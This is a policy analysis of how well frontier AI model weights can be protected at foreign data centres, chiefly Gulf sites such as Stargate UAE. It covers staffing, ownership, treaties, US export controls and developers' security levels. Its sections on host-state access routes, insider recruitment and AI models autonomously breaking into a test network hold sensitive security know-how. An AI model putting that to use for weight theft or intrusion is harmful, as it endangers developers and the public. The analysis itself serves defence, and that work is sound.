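An American-run data centre can still have a local landlord, local guards and local engineers in the plant room. Home-country operation is therefore a matter of degree, and each layer of home-country control limits a different power of the host.

| Layer from the home state | What it makes harder for the host | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Entering as landlord, reading the plans, choosing the builders | Expropriate the site, withhold permits |
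| Operator | Asking friendly managers for a favour | Give legal orders to the operator's local subsidiary |
| On-site staff | Recruiting people through their families or careers | Refuse visas, detain staff, watch them after work |
| Guards | Getting a visitor past the gate unsearched | Send police or soldiers |
| Remote administrators | Putting pressure on people who control the software | Reach the machines by hand, cut the cable |
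| Holders of the keys | Ordering someone to decrypt the weights | Attack machines that are already running |

The owner of a building has ordinary reasons to enter it, holds its drawings and usually hires the people who repair it. If the landlord is a company close to the host government, the host may not need police powers to get in. An American owner removes that route, but will normally operate through a locally registered subsidiary, which the host can regulate and, as a last resort, take over.

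A home-country operator makes informal requests for access from the host riskier. A manager at a local state-owned company might lose their job for refusing to let a security officer look around, whereas an American manager could be prosecuted at home for agreeing, and would probably ask for a written order. The host can issue one, but the home state is then likely to hear of it.

Home-country staff are harder for the host to recruit as spies because their parents don't live in the host state, their next job doesn't depend on it, and investigators at home can check their records before they leave. But they still live under local law, so the host can enter their flats, listen to their phones and arrest them over a traffic accident. Frequent rotation gives the host's officers less time to study each person, but requires more staff. Keeping two people in a Red Zone at all times takes nine custodians,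 which means 12 to 18 people a year if each stays for six to nine months, the limit that the Senate committee recommended after the Moscow embassy scandal.

Guards from the home country are less likely than local guards to let someone in as a favour to the local police. They cannot lawfully fight officers who arrive with a warrant, so in a seizure they are mainly useful for delaying entry for the few seconds the machines need to erase themselves. The operator's lawyers should find out beforehand whether even locking a door would be a crime.

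Remote administration protects the weights more than the guards do. An administrator in Texas can install updates and restart servers in Abu Dhabi, so nobody in the host state needs a login to the weight enclave. The published memory attacks also require control of the server's main software. If that control stays in Texas, the host has to recruit a technician in one country and an administrator in another, or find a flaw in the software. However, remote administration requires a permanent link into an otherwise isolated network, and even paired encryption devices may not fully secure that link.

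Keeping the keys in the home state protects the weights against decryption orders and after a shutdown, though not while the model runs.

Power and cooling are the hardest systems to staff with people from the home country. Chillers and transformers need technicians who can arrive within an hour or so, and manufacturers often insist on sending their own. An operator can normally keep these technicians out of the Red Zones, but a burst cooling pipe above a row of servers may need a plumber immediately. At least one home-country engineer on every shift should know this equipment well enough to judge whether a proposed repair is necessary.

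### When the escort cannot follow the work

A staffing rule can fail even when everyone follows it, as happened with Microsoft's cloud service for the US Department of Defense. For about a decade, Microsoft let engineers in China help maintain the department's systems. Government rules allowed only US citizens and permanent residents to access the data, so Microsoft had American "digital escorts" with security clearances enter the engineers' commands for them.

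The newsroom ProPublica revealed the practice in July 2025 and reported that many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. One recruiter had advertised the work at a starting rate of $18 an hour. An escort who can't read a script has no way to tell whether it repairs a server or installs a back door. Within days, Microsoft announced that teams in China would no longer support the department's systems. Nobody has publicly reported a theft through the programme.

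A data centre abroad could make the same mistake with hardware. Two cleared Americans might watch a local technician replace a memory module without knowing what an interposer looks like. Escorts therefore need to be able to do the job they are watching, and people with that skill cost much more than $18 an hour, especially in a country where they may not want to live. It would often be simpler for the escorts to do the repair themselves.

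### Who owns, builds and runs the Gulf sites

| Site | Money and construction | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 pays for the buildings and leads construction | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Microsoft's data centres in the UAE | Microsoft, with further capacity from a G42 subsidiary | Microsoft |
| Humain's data centres in Saudi Arabia | Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Humain, with some capacity planned for American companies |

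According to an official statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*, G42 is responsible for building the data centre and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are responsible for operating it, with Cisco supplying network security. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 is also paying for the buildings. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, so the host has had the kind of access during construction that the Soviet Union had when the American embassy in Moscow was built. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists the partners and the planned capacity but does not mention American supervision of the building work. Without such supervision, an SL5 enclave there would need a new shell inside the existing one.

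OpenAI's fullest public account of security abroad is a short policy document, *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*. In it, OpenAI promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models and states that "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval." This rule governs authorised access, but does not show whether someone could steal the weights. OpenAI also lists hardware-backed security among its protections, without giving details. The systems planned for Stargate UAE are Grace Blackwell GB300s, whose Grace processor falls outside NVIDIA's current confidential-computing design. "Hardware-backed security" may therefore mean something weaker than encryption that hides the weights from the building's owner.

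The same document leaves OpenAI free to keep its best models at home. One of the company's stated principles is to maintain the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. It plans to review the risks before deploying each new model, and accepts that some advanced models may be incompatible with certain locations. This case-by-case review resembles the SL5 draft's idea of covered models, although OpenAI doesn't tie the decision to a particular security level.

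Oracle's public comments have been mostly about customers. In the partners' joint launch announcement of May 2025, reported by the business site Verdict, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that Stargate pairs the company's cloud with "nation-scale sovereign" infrastructure. To an Emirati ministry, "sovereign" means that its data stays in the country, which is less reassuring to an American developer worried about its weights.

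Microsoft has discussed weights more openly. In a Reuters interview published by Free Malaysia Today as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that a second phase of the company's partnership with G42 might involve exporting model weights. He acknowledged that weights could not be encrypted while in use and thought promising technical solutions were at least a year away. Until then, one option was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with tighter limits on who could enter.

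Microsoft (2025) reports that by November 2025 it was using chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft itself. Running a model requires its weights, so copies of some closed American models are probably in the country, although Microsoft's phrase "provide access" could also cover requests forwarded to servers elsewhere. Its almost 1,000 employees and related staff there were of 40 nationalities and included nearly 100 engineers. Microsoft doesn't say how many of them can enter the most sensitive rooms, but the workforce as a whole is far from the all-American staff that clearance rules would require.

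The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between them. It commits both to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and export controls. According to Free Malaysia Today, Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries. Arbitration in London avoids the Emirati courts, and the penalties would hurt a company whose controlling owner also oversees the UAE's security services. But Microsoft would first have to show that G42 had broken the contract, and a fine would not bring back stolen weights. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had not received a full briefing and doubted that the safeguards would stop Chinese espionage.

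Saudi Arabia has kept more control over operations. Humain has permission to buy American chips itself, and in November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. A foreign tenant there can control its own servers but relies on Humain for the building. This arrangement is a weaker starting point for SL5 than Stargate UAE, where the operators are American.

### The assurance about American operators

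In May 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tried to reassure critics of the Gulf deals. According to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*, he wrote that the US would authorise advanced data centres in the UAE or elsewhere only if they worked with US-approved operators and cloud providers. His six examples were all American: Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business.

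The assurance did not last in that form. Six months later, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, and did not mention American operators. By July 2026, G42 was on the US government's list of approved recipients in its own right.

Lutnick and his colleagues mainly discussed chips. He promised to prevent the "diversion" of American technology, and his critics in the Senate worried that it would end up in Russia or China. But the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, claimed that the arrangement set a new "Gold Standard" for securing models as well as chips, according to Fortune (2025).

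Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the announcements, lists what remained undisclosed: the physical and cyber security conditions, who could access the data centres remotely, what compliance information Washington would receive, and what penalties it could impose. It was also unclear whether G42 would own the whole cluster and rent most of it to American companies. G42 was reportedly due to receive a fifth of the 500,000 chips the deal allowed each year. If it runs its share on the same campus, its staff will have a routine reason to be near American weights.

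### Data embassies

The law firm Reed Smith defines a data embassy as a data centre in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia created the first in 2017 by agreement with Luxembourg. It keeps backup copies of essential government databases there so that the state could keep working if an enemy disabled or occupied its territory. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian part of the building without permission.

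The arrangement works partly because Luxembourg has little reason to break it. Estonia chose a fellow member of the European Union and NATO that has no obvious use for Estonian land records. The data fits in a server room that people seldom need to visit. A developer with a gigawatt campus full of extremely valuable software would ask much more of its host.

Saudi Arabia has proposed offering similar status on a commercial scale. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, describes three kinds of hub. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* and Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) compare them.

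| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use only | The foreign government's, under a treaty with Saudi Arabia |
| Extended | An outside operator | The law of the state that has the treaty with Saudi Arabia |
| Virtual | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | An approved foreign state's, for customers' content |

An American developer would want the extended hub, because private hubs are only for governments. The United States would first have to sign a treaty with Saudi Arabia. The virtual hub looks easier to set up but offers less. The provider would be a Saudi company, and the weights would count as customer content only if the developer were the provider's customer instead of running the service itself.

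The draft may never become law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not yet enacted. Analysts cited by Computer Weekly had expected the law to help the kingdom obtain restricted American chips, but NVIDIA announced a first sale of 18,000 in May 2025 without the law in place, so the kingdom did not have to give up any jurisdiction first.

Legal immunity would help most against open legal demands. A prosecutor could not order a search of the hub or demand a decryption key from its operator, and a local creditor could not have the servers seized. Any forced entry would also be an obvious violation, because it would break a treaty. But if the treaty covers only data, the host could still arrest a technician on the way home. Like diplomatic law, immunity would do little against covert access or a host that has become willing to break the treaty.

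A treaty for an SL5 site would therefore have to cover more than data. It would need to guarantee visas for custodians, protect them from arrest for doing their jobs, let sealed shipments enter unopened, and allow home-country crews to build the enclave. It would also need a rule for emergency access, since no host will agree to keep its firefighters out of a burning building. The two sides could agree that fire crews may enter once the machines have erased their keys.

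### American export conditions, 2025 to 2026

The United States can also set security conditions itself, because most advanced AI chips fall under its export controls. Between January 2025 and November 2026, it introduced a control on weights but never enforced it. Over the same period, it attached security terms to chip licences instead, and then stopped requiring licences for the main buyers in the UAE.

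| Date | Measure | Consequence for weights at a site in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Security conditions for storing the most advanced closed weights abroad |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the rule | No conditions in practice |
| September and November 2025 | Chip licences for Microsoft, G42 and Humain | Indirect protection, through security terms in the licences |
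| July 2026 | UAE moved to a favoured export group | No licence for approved recipients, and so no licence terms |
| November 2026 | Formal removal of the diffusion rule | No export category for weights |

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was the Biden administration's attempt at a worldwide system. It created the first American export control on model weights, which applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that American companies could still take such weights to most countries without a licence, but could store the weights of the most advanced models abroad only under stringent security conditions.

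Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a separate three-tier system for chips. Eighteen allies faced almost no limits, and countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Most others, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, had quotas that could rise if data centre providers met strong security standards. A Gulf government that wanted more chips would have had a direct reason to accept tighter security.

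Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Trump administration announced a few days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule. As the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, the rule was still legally in effect, so companies had to decide how much risk to take by ignoring it.

For a time, conditions on individual chip sales filled part of the gap. Microsoft's licences of September 2025 came with what it called "updated and stringent" safeguards. The Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It did not publish these requirements and was still discussing them with the companies when it announced the sales. Outsiders can't tell whether the terms covered the theft of weights, but the terms gave American officials a legal reason to ask questions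 and the power to stop the next shipment.

The rule of 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), changed this for the UAE by moving it into Country Group A:5, alongside long-standing American allies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that access to AI chips is limited to approved entities. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) likewise sets out to correct some press coverage that described chips and military goods as licence-free for the whole country.

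The rule's text still requires a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list contains UAE government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. Anthropic is not on it. Other state-owned Emirati companies and government contractors have to apply, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days.

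The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies by then or successfully reapply. This keeps some of Washington's leverage, although the expiry would not recover chips they had already received. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would bring it further under American law, but Emirati officers would still have power over its staff and buildings in Abu Dhabi.

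Just Security argues that the July rule gave up most of Washington's control for little in return. G42 can now host frontier models without the security conditions that applied to its earlier shipments, and the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments. On this view, weights may become harder to protect because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. BIS says the change recognises a defence partner that supported the United States against Iran, and notes that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE. However, that officer's job is to watch for smuggled goods. The rule covers chips, satellites and military equipment, but sets no security standard for buildings that hold weights.

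Another of Just Security's objections is now somewhat weaker. It warned in July that nothing would now stop Chinese companies from renting chips in the UAE over the internet. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a worldwide licence requirement for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and is equivalent to about 760 NVIDIA H100 chips. The July rule left requirements of this type in force for approved companies, so the new one should apply to G42 too.

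Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule also removed the diffusion rule's export category for weights. This was the last formal control on weights, though BIS confirmed that the diffusion rule had never been enforced. A developer that wants to put frontier weights in Abu Dhabi must therefore rely on its own judgement and its contracts for security terms that an export licence might once have imposed.

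### The case for a dependent host

Supporters of the Gulf projects can argue that a host with much to lose is more reliable than any contract. The UAE's data centres run on American chips and will need replacements from American companies for years. Just Security's 2025 analysis concluded that China could not export chips in anything like the quantities the United States was offering. The UAE also relies on American forces for part of its defence and earns money from hosting every year, while it could steal a particular model only once.

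Its leaders also own part of OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that MGX, a G42-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, bought shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. MGX would lose money if OpenAI's weights reached a competitor.

G42's break with its Chinese suppliers gives the argument some support. International Intrigue's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE AI firm after secret US government talks* recounts that, under American offers and threats, G42's chief executive announced in late 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, and a few months later that it had sold its holdings in China. A G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called working with American companies on advanced technology a "strategic commercial decision". The company gave up business to get American technology, which suggests that it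 would not lightly risk losing it. However, a commercial decision can change when commercial terms change. Just Security also reported in 2026 that American officials' concerns about G42's ties to Huawei may have slowed chip deliveries to G42.

China also has leverage over the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It is one of the largest trading partners of both, and part of the money they have promised to invest in the United States comes from oil sales to China. Neither government would therefore want to offend Beijing by refusing a request for discreet help.

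### Open seizure and deniable help

A host's dependence on the home country deters it from openly seizing the weights far more than from secretly helping another state get them, because secret help might never be discovered. Suppose, as an illustration, that punishment would cost the host $50 billion in lost chips, investment and military support. Punishment is almost certain after an open seizure, so the weights would have to be worth more than $50 billion to the host. If secret help carried only a 2 percent chance of discovery and punishment, the expected cost would be $1 billion. RAND's top-tier attacker would spend up to that much on a single operation, so a rival state could afford to pay the host enough to cover the risk. If the chance were 20 percent, the host would need $10 billion.

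The chance of punishment depends on the home state's willingness to punish the host as well as its ability to detect a violation. The United States might hesitate to punish a government that hosts its troops and, by BIS's estimate, has more than $1 trillion invested in the country. Just Security also points to financial ties between President Trump's family and the royal owner of G42 through a cryptocurrency company. Such a host may reasonably expect a milder response than the officially stated one.

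In 1985 American investigators caught Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, passing secrets to Israel. Few countries depended more on American weapons and aid, but that dependence did not prevent the operation. Pollard spent 30 years in prison, but even after proving what had happened, the United States did not use its heaviest penalty against Israel, which was to end the alliance and cut off aid.

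The threat to withhold chips also works slowly. A host keeps the servers it already has, which may be useful for three to six years, so each delivery gives it more to use after a break with Washington. Just Security wrote in 2025 that dissatisfied Gulf governments might freeze their payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to take control of the chips. Sending hardware in yearly batches, with the newest last, would preserve more leverage than filling a campus at once.

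The promise of future supplies has to be credible too, because a host that expects to lose its chips anyway has less reason to keep to the agreement. American policy has changed direction several times in two years. In November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax companies that build data centres abroad. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes the threat as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

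A developer can make secretly helping a theft riskier by improving the odds of tracing it. It could give each site a copy of the model with slightly different weights, so that it could tell which site a stolen copy came from. But it would need the stolen copy, or at least enough of its answers, and a state that runs the model only in its own laboratories will not provide either. Careful records from inside the site are more likely to help, provided that a copy of them is sent to the home country every day.

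An agreement can also penalise acts that are easier to prove than theft. BIS has already said that countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule may face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export status, and that the companies involved may face sanctions. A treaty on weights could attach similar penalties to refusing visas for custodians, opening a sealed shipment or keeping American inspectors out after an alarm, even without proof that the host had copied anything.

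Penalties cannot deter a foreign agent inside the host's security service, so an agreement should also keep local officers away from the machines and require the host to investigate its own people when the developer reports anything suspicious.

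## Whether sites at home reach the top level

A developer that turns down a site in Abu Dhabi will probably put the same weights in Texas or Virginia, so the host state's powers are a reason to reject the foreign site only if the home site would be safer. If a top-priority operation to steal the weights would succeed at either site, the developer loses little security by going abroad. But if a home site could stop that operation, the choice of country might decide whether the weights stay secret.

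### How secure developers are today

Frontier developers do not publish their security levels. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated at a conference in May 2025 that most of them were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have had some SL4 measures, and others were much further behind. Thiergart also said that copies of weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own computers, including laptops, where a data centre's security would not protect them.

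The estimate is a year and a half old, and developers have probably improved since. But SL3 is meant to stop criminals and disgruntled employees, and a developer that has just reached it is still two levels below the top.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, because off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several measures on its SL5 list did not exist yet. RAND had excluded anything that needed new research or might prove infeasible, so the missing measures needed engineering, money and years of work.

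Nevo's proposal for a national programme, published by the think tank IFP, indicates how much of that work remains in the United States. Officials would first study whether they could upgrade existing government or commercial buildings. They would then build small prototypes that run models but don't train them from scratch. Full-scale sites would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and companies would help run them, much like the American national laboratories. Nevo doubts that anyone will build such a site without government support.

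### What developers promise

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework that sets out how they will protect more dangerous models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3. It includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot unconditionally follow alone.

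Even those recommendations are below SL5. Anthropic expects SL4 to be about right once AI can automate AI research. At that point, Anthropic aims to stop attackers backed by the most capable states. By RAND's definitions, SL4 would stop most of those states' routine operations but not their few highest-priority ones.

ASL-3 also is not designed to stop some of the people a host state could most easily use. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". If "insiders" includes employees of the company that owns the data centre, the standard does not require protection against a skilled technician there, whether the site is in Virginia or Abu Dhabi.

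According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The company changed its approach in February 2026, arguing that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones. That concern is reasonable, but under the new approach a developer's security may depend on how much its competitors are willing to spend. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for every frontier developer to protect its whole development environment, and lists well-resourced states among the likely attackers.

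OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made vaguer or weaker promises. According to Nevo's 2025 proposal, DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these frameworks often, so both positions may have changed. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and said it had scaled up testing of its security controls to suit such a model. This is sensible, but a promise of appropriate controls is much harder to check than a promise to withstand a particular kind of attacker.

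None of this is a commitment to reach SL5 at home. Critics who object to a foreign site because it would not reach SL5 are therefore holding it to a higher standard than these developers have promised for their American sites.

### The timetable

The Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, but the models that most need it could arrive sooner. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic hopes to have made a strong majority of the changes in its main security programme by 1 July 2027. A developer may therefore have a model that needs SL5 for a year or more before any site in any country can provide it.

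Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes an attempt to find out what extreme security would involve. In February 2026 the company proposed a very small mock research environment with isolated networks, limited remote connections and similarly strict physical security. By May, after initial discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes and used them to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so it had evidently become more hopeful.

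However, physical protection is unfinished at home too. Anthropic had not concentrated on the matching physical controls, which matter most where a host state can enter the building. It added physical security at data centres to its goals only in October 2026, because it was building more data centres of its own.

### Whether anyone can keep a file in daily use from a determined state

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. The attacker can spend years looking for a way in and needs to succeed only once. The experts' doubt is most plausible for a file in daily use. A government can lock a rarely needed secret in a safe, but a model's weights have to be readable in thousands of chips for as long as the model runs, and people have to repair those chips and update the software.

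Sceptics can also argue that no company would accept the necessary measures. An isolated network and hardware from a few trusted suppliers would slow research down, so managers are likely to choose something weaker and call it equivalent. RAND's interviews give this some support. The SL4 and SL5 measures that drew the most disagreement were those expected to do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or infeasible.

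The main reply is that SL5 doesn't require perfect protection, and that the weights have to stay secret only while they are valuable. If a site has a 10 percent chance each year of having its weights stolen, the chance of a theft is 19 percent over two years and 41 percent over five. A developer might accept a 19 percent risk for a model that will be out of date in two years, but a government that wanted to keep the same model secret for five years would probably call the site insecure. RAND's definition of SL5 doesn't set a period, so experts could agree on the yearly risk and still disagree about whether SL5 is possible.

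The public record cannot settle the dispute. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that knows of no theft may have strong defences, or may have failed to detect a theft.

If the sceptics are right, neither a data centre in Texas nor one in Abu Dhabi will reach SL5, and developers should compare sites by how likely the weights are to be stolen from each. They should also prepare for a rival to have the model. If the sceptics are right only that companies are unwilling to take the necessary measures, a government could bring sites at home up to SL5 by paying for those measures or requiring them.

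### AI models that break into networks

A well-defended network used to be safe from most attackers because breaking in took rare skills and weeks of work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models can now break into such a network without human help, at least in a test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. It follows many of the best practices in cyber defence, and its designers did not plant a way in. The figures below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

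| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company would normally have people who could notice an intruder and cut the connection, and 15 hours might give them time to do so.

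Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category, Elite. The attackers SL5 is meant to stop have skills years ahead of public knowledge, so the Elite challenges are probably the better guide to whether a model could replace them.

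In April 2026 the best model completed an easier AISI network in only three of ten attempts, but models' hacking ability is growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Length here means the time a human expert would need. If that rate continued through two years of planning and construction, models could complete tasks about 34 times longer by the time the data centre opened.

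These attacks take about the same resources whether the developer is in Texas or Abu Dhabi. SL5's air gap should prevent an AI model on the internet from reaching the weight enclave in either place. But the model could still break into computers at the developer's offices, builders and equipment suppliers, and find floor plans, staff records and delivery schedules that would help someone get inside.

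Cheap hacking could nevertheless help a host state more than it helps a distant attacker. A host with few good hackers already has the police, customs and utilities, and AI could supply some of the skill it lacks. Safeguards on commercial models would hinder it only temporarily. AISI found that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones by about seven months on the easier network, according to the AI news site The Decoder. A long run with one open model cost as little as $1.19. A small host might therefore need less help from a top-tier state than it would have in 2024.

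Defenders can use AI too, and a frontier developer has its newest model before anyone else. The developer can use that model to search its own software for flaws and repair them before attackers have a similar model. This works equally well for sites at home and abroad, provided the developer can install the repairs quickly on an isolated network.

### How much the host adds

The harm from a host's extra powers depends on the rest of the site's security. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that those powers give a top-priority operation an independent 15 percent chance of success, and that its chance through ordinary routes, such as hacking and bribery, is the same in both countries.

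| Chance of success through ordinary routes | Home site | Foreign site | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 91.5% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 10% | 23.5% | 13.5 points |
| 2% | 2% | 16.7% | 14.7 points |

A developer at SL2 or SL3 is probably near the top of the table if a leading state makes stealing its weights a priority. Moving abroad then adds little risk, because the attacker would be likely to succeed at home too. Near the bottom of the table, the foreign site is about eight times as likely to lose the weights as the home site, so the choice of country matters most to developers that have fixed nearly all their other security weaknesses.

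That reasoning applies only to the strongest attackers. A moderately skilled intelligence service might have little chance against an SL3 site on another continent, but a good chance against the same site in its own capital, where it can send in an inspector or recruit a guard. For a developer worried about such a service, hosting weights abroad can greatly increase the risk, even at today's security levels.

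### What home offers, and what it often lacks

At home, the developer's own government can investigate spies, vet staff and send police if intruders outnumber the guards. Courts can also punish thieves. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. American prosecutors charged the engineer in 2024, which did not prevent the theft but may deter other employees. A technician who steals weights abroad with the host government's approval has much less to fear.

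Developers do not yet benefit fully from these powers. Government vetting of their staff may need new legislation, although Nevo points to the rules for American nuclear plants as a precedent. A friendly government also does not guarantee security. RAND cites a 2023 American intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States, where all of these powers already applied.

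Many sites at home are also in buildings poorly suited to the top level of protection. A developer that rents part of an ordinary commercial data centre shares power and cooling with other tenants, whose technicians have good reasons to be nearby. It can't easily add a continuous enclosure around racks that are already running, or find out what the original builders left in the walls. A developer building a new campus abroad can include shielding and separate utilities from the start, and can guard the construction.

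But a new campus in Texas can have the same features, so design is an advantage of the foreign site only if the alternative is an old building or a long wait. The developer also has to use the opportunity that new construction offers. At Stargate UAE, where G42 leads the construction, an enclave might begin with the same doubts about the security of its walls as an old hall in Virginia, and the host state could exploit any flaws.

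The home government could shorten the wait to open a data centre. Thiergart suggests offering developers cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, if they reach a given security level. Companies go abroad largely to open sooner, so such an offer would weaken their reason for leaving and reward better security.

### Gaps that money can close and gaps that depend on sovereignty

Today's sites fall short of SL5 partly because they lack equipment or experience that a developer can acquire in either country. Other SL5 protections depend on who governs the territory.

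| Missing protection | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded enclosure | Money and construction time | The same, plus visas for trusted builders |
| Isolated network | Money and slower research | The same |
| Chips that resist physical attack | Years of work by chipmakers | The same, with more depending on the result |
| Trained custodians | Pay and training | Higher pay, frequent rotation and visas |
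| Vetting against government files | New law or a government partnership | Mostly limited to staff from home |
| Investigation of suspected spies | Home agencies, with full legal powers | The host's agencies, if they are willing |
| Freedom from hostile searches and orders | Trust in the home government and its courts | A treaty that the host can break |

A developer with enough money can narrow the gaps in the last three rows by staffing the enclave from home, keeping the keys in its home country and making the machines erase themselves when someone breaks in. These measures don't give the developer's government the right to arrest a foreign spy in Abu Dhabi, nor do they stop the host country from detaining an employee.

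Realistic testing is another protection that depends on where the data centre is. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, deception and physical break-ins. In Texas, the American government could authorise such an exercise and keep it secret from the guards. In Abu Dhabi, American intelligence officers would need the host government's consent. The host would then know when to watch, and might learn which methods worked. A developer could send private testers instead, but they would lack the government's secret tools, and the local police might arrest them.

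The gaps at home can also last for years, because a government has to decide to close them. Congress could authorise vetting and pay for a secure site, or it could leave both to the companies. Abroad, a second government also has to agree and keep to the agreement for as long as the site holds the weights.
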